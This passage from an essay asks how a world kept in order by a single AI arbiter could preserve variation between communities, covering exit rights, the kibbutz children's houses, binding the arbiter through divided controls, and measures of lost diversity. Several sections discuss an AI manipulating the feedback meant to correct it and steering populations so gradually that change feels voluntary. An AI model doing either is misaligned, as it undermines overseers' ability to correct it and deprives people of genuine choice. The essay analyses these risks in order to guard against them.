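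The community would have to do more than that. Each child could have regular private meetings with an adult from outside and, from the age of twelve, spend some weeks of each year elsewhere. At sixteen, they could leave without permission and receive the same grant as an adult. If one parent left and the other stayed, a family court outside the community would decide where a young child lived.

The founders would publish in advance what they expect and how they will measure it, so that others can learn from the experiment. If more families apply than there are places, the founders can choose among them by lottery, and researchers can compare the children who got in with those who did not. The researchers would also have to follow the people who leave, because those who stay are the ones the arrangement suits. Once the first children have grown up, all of them, including those who moved away,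 could vote on whether the practice continues. That would give the people who bore most of the risk more say than the adults who chose it.

Something very like this happened in Israel's kibbutzim, which were communal farming settlements. From about 1920, children in most of them slept in children's houses. Researchers later found that infants who slept there were less often securely attached to their mothers than kibbutz infants who slept at home. Kibbutzim gradually moved children back to their parents' homes, and by the end of the 1990s the practice had disappeared. It ended without a ban from any world authority, but it had lasted some seventy years, partly because children had to grow up before anyone could hear what they thought of it. An arbiter that forbade the houses at the start would have spared some children an unhappy childhood, but many people would still believe that the idea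 might work.

### Cruelty, danger and unequal neighbours

Some communities would be much crueller than a kibbutz. Kukathas replies that a state strong enough to stop every cruelty can also commit far worse ones, and twentieth-century history supports him. But this is mainly an argument against creating a powerful centre, and in a world kept in order by one AI system, that centre already exists. Telling the system to tolerate a cruelty would not make it less powerful.

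Ramsahoye would allow the authorities to intervene, without violence, when a regime uses the principle of non-interference to trap its members. This is a better rule than tolerating everything or correcting every custom, because it protects people's ability to judge for themselves. But the interventions it allows can expand. If a girl needs physics, three languages and familiarity with other religions to have a real choice about whether to leave, protecting that choice could lead to one school curriculum for the whole world. Being free to leave doesn't help animals, so their protection would have to come from the minimum rules or from people who speak for them.

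Dangerous technology is the clearest case for overruling a community. Enforcement sometimes requires little intrusion. The International Atomic Energy Agency counts nuclear material and treats about eight kilograms of plutonium as enough for a possible bomb, so its inspectors don't need to examine people's religion or family life. Preventing someone from making a plague with common laboratory equipment would require much closer surveillance. Technology therefore limits how narrow the arbiter's remit can be, and each discovery that makes mass killing easier would give the arbiter a reason to widen it. Other countries would also need a way to challenge the arbiter when it calls a project dangerous, especially if the project is a rival AI.

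A community may also disappear without anyone breaking a rule or attacking it. If a town of 1,000 people loses 2 per cent of its population to a nearby city each year and does not replace them, it will have about 500 people left after 34 years. Those who leave may be better off in the city. But young people may also leave because their friends have, and the last to go may regret that nothing remains. Carlsmith's (2025) talk *Can goodness compete?* raises the harsher possibility that good values might lose out to "locust-like" ones. A culture that cares only about growing can outcompete one that spends some of its resources on living well.

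Fixed votes and limits on land purchase, like those in Åland, would slow this down. Ramsahoye also wants defences against manipulative ideas to be reliably stronger than the means of spreading them. Without such defences, he says, the system may have to exclude or even eliminate expansionist cultures. Giving the system that power would be dangerous, since every religion that seeks converts is expansionist.

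Persuasion by a shared AI is harder to guard against than any of these, because people who no longer want to leave don't have to be stopped. Ramsahoye describes AI that steers a population so gradually that people experience the change as voluntary, and also describes states that create citizens whose values are fixed in advance. In either case, emigration could be zero even if everyone were free to leave.

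Leibo and colleagues address a related worry, that AI might manipulate the feedback meant to correct it. They call for decentralised feedback that gets stronger under attack, which is more a goal than a design. A more practical step would be to separate judging from advising, so that the AI that rules on disputes does not also teach children or counsel voters. Several advisers trained by different organisations on different data would also help, though today's rival models give such similar answers that having more companies adds little variety.

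Communities that use no AI advice would be even more useful. If opinions on a moral question shifted in every community with AI advisers but not in those without, people would have reason to suspect manipulation. This would not prove it, because communities that refuse AI are unusual in other ways. A fairer test would be to introduce a new adviser on randomly chosen dates in communities that had volunteered for it.

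### Whether the order-keeper could bind itself

Courts sometimes allow variation on purpose. The European Court of Human Rights gives countries a "margin of appreciation", meaning some freedom to apply rights differently. The margin is wider on moral questions about which European laws disagree, and it narrows as countries converge. In 1981 the court ruled against Northern Ireland's ban on sex between men, partly because most member states no longer thought such laws necessary. The ruling was right, but the same reasoning would end any experiment once enough other places had settled on a different answer. If all those places had made the same mistake, the last place that still disagreed would be the best hope of correcting it.

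A supreme authority can also break its promises. King John agreed to Magna Carta in June 1215 and persuaded the Pope to annul it by the end of August. Later English kings were more reliable because they needed Parliament's money. An AI that ran its own power stations and factories would need nobody's money, so its designers would have to make it depend on others for something else. They might divide the controls of its enforcement machines among nine countries and require six to approve any action. Any four could then stop it from suppressing a harmless experiment by refusing their approval.

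The same four countries could also stop the arbiter from destroying a laboratory that was making a plague. An arbiter that four countries can block is no longer a singleton in Bostrom's sense, because it cannot prevent every threat to its supremacy. If nobody outside can stop the AI, a limit on its power lasts only as long as the AI's goals favor keeping to it.

An AI might keep such a promise better than any king, but only if its developers had managed to give it the right goals. The promise also should not be absolute, because a pledge in 1700 never to interfere in local customs would have protected slavery.

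A more modest promise would make overruling local practices slow and public. Except where lives are at risk, the arbiter could end a practice only after an outside panel had agreed, the people affected had spoken and several years had passed. The ban would expire after fifteen years unless the panel renewed it. The delay would leave some victims without help for years, but the expiry date would bring a mistaken ban up for review even if everyone had stopped thinking about it.

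### Signs that variation is disappearing

People living under such an order might not notice a gradual loss of variety, so somebody other than the arbiter would have to measure it. Counting different laws is a start, but it can mislead because it ignores how common each law is. Suppose a hundred countries have four different inheritance rules between them. If each rule is equally common, the effective number of rules, by the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used for metaphors, is 4. If 97 countries share one rule and the other three each have their own, the effective number is only 1.18.

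A similar adjustment works for advisers and funders. If n of them make decisions with an average correlation of ρ, they are worth roughly

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. This formula comes from survey statistics and is only an approximation here. A hundred funders with a correlation of 0.05 are worth about 17 independent ones, and with a correlation of 0.3 they are worth about three. An inventor turned away by the first few would then have little reason to go on asking.

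| What to measure | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Effective number of rules on matters such as marriage, schooling and property | It falls without anyone having compared the results |
| Correlation between the decisions of funders, courts and advisers | It rises, especially after they adopt the same model |
| Months of income it takes to leave a community, and how many people say they want to leave but cannot | Either rises |
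| New communities founded each decade, and how many fail | Few start, or none fail |
| How reforms spread | They appear everywhere at once instead of starting somewhere and spreading |
| Arbiter's rulings on matters inside one polity | Their share grows, or outside panels stop reversing any |
| Moral opinions in places with and without AI advice | Only the places with advice change, and all in the same direction |

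A decline in measured variation is not always bad. Laws on slavery vary less across the world than they did in 1800, and this is an improvement, because people saw what the alternatives did to those who lived under them. The decline is worrying when it happens before anybody has tried the alternatives. An arbiter could also meet its targets for variation by subsidising folk costumes and festivals while property and family law became the same everywhere, so the measures should concentrate on differences that affect how people live.

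All these measures need a baseline from before the order begins. Some baselines are already getting harder to collect because people may let language models answer for them, as Schaeffer and colleagues suspected their own participants of doing.
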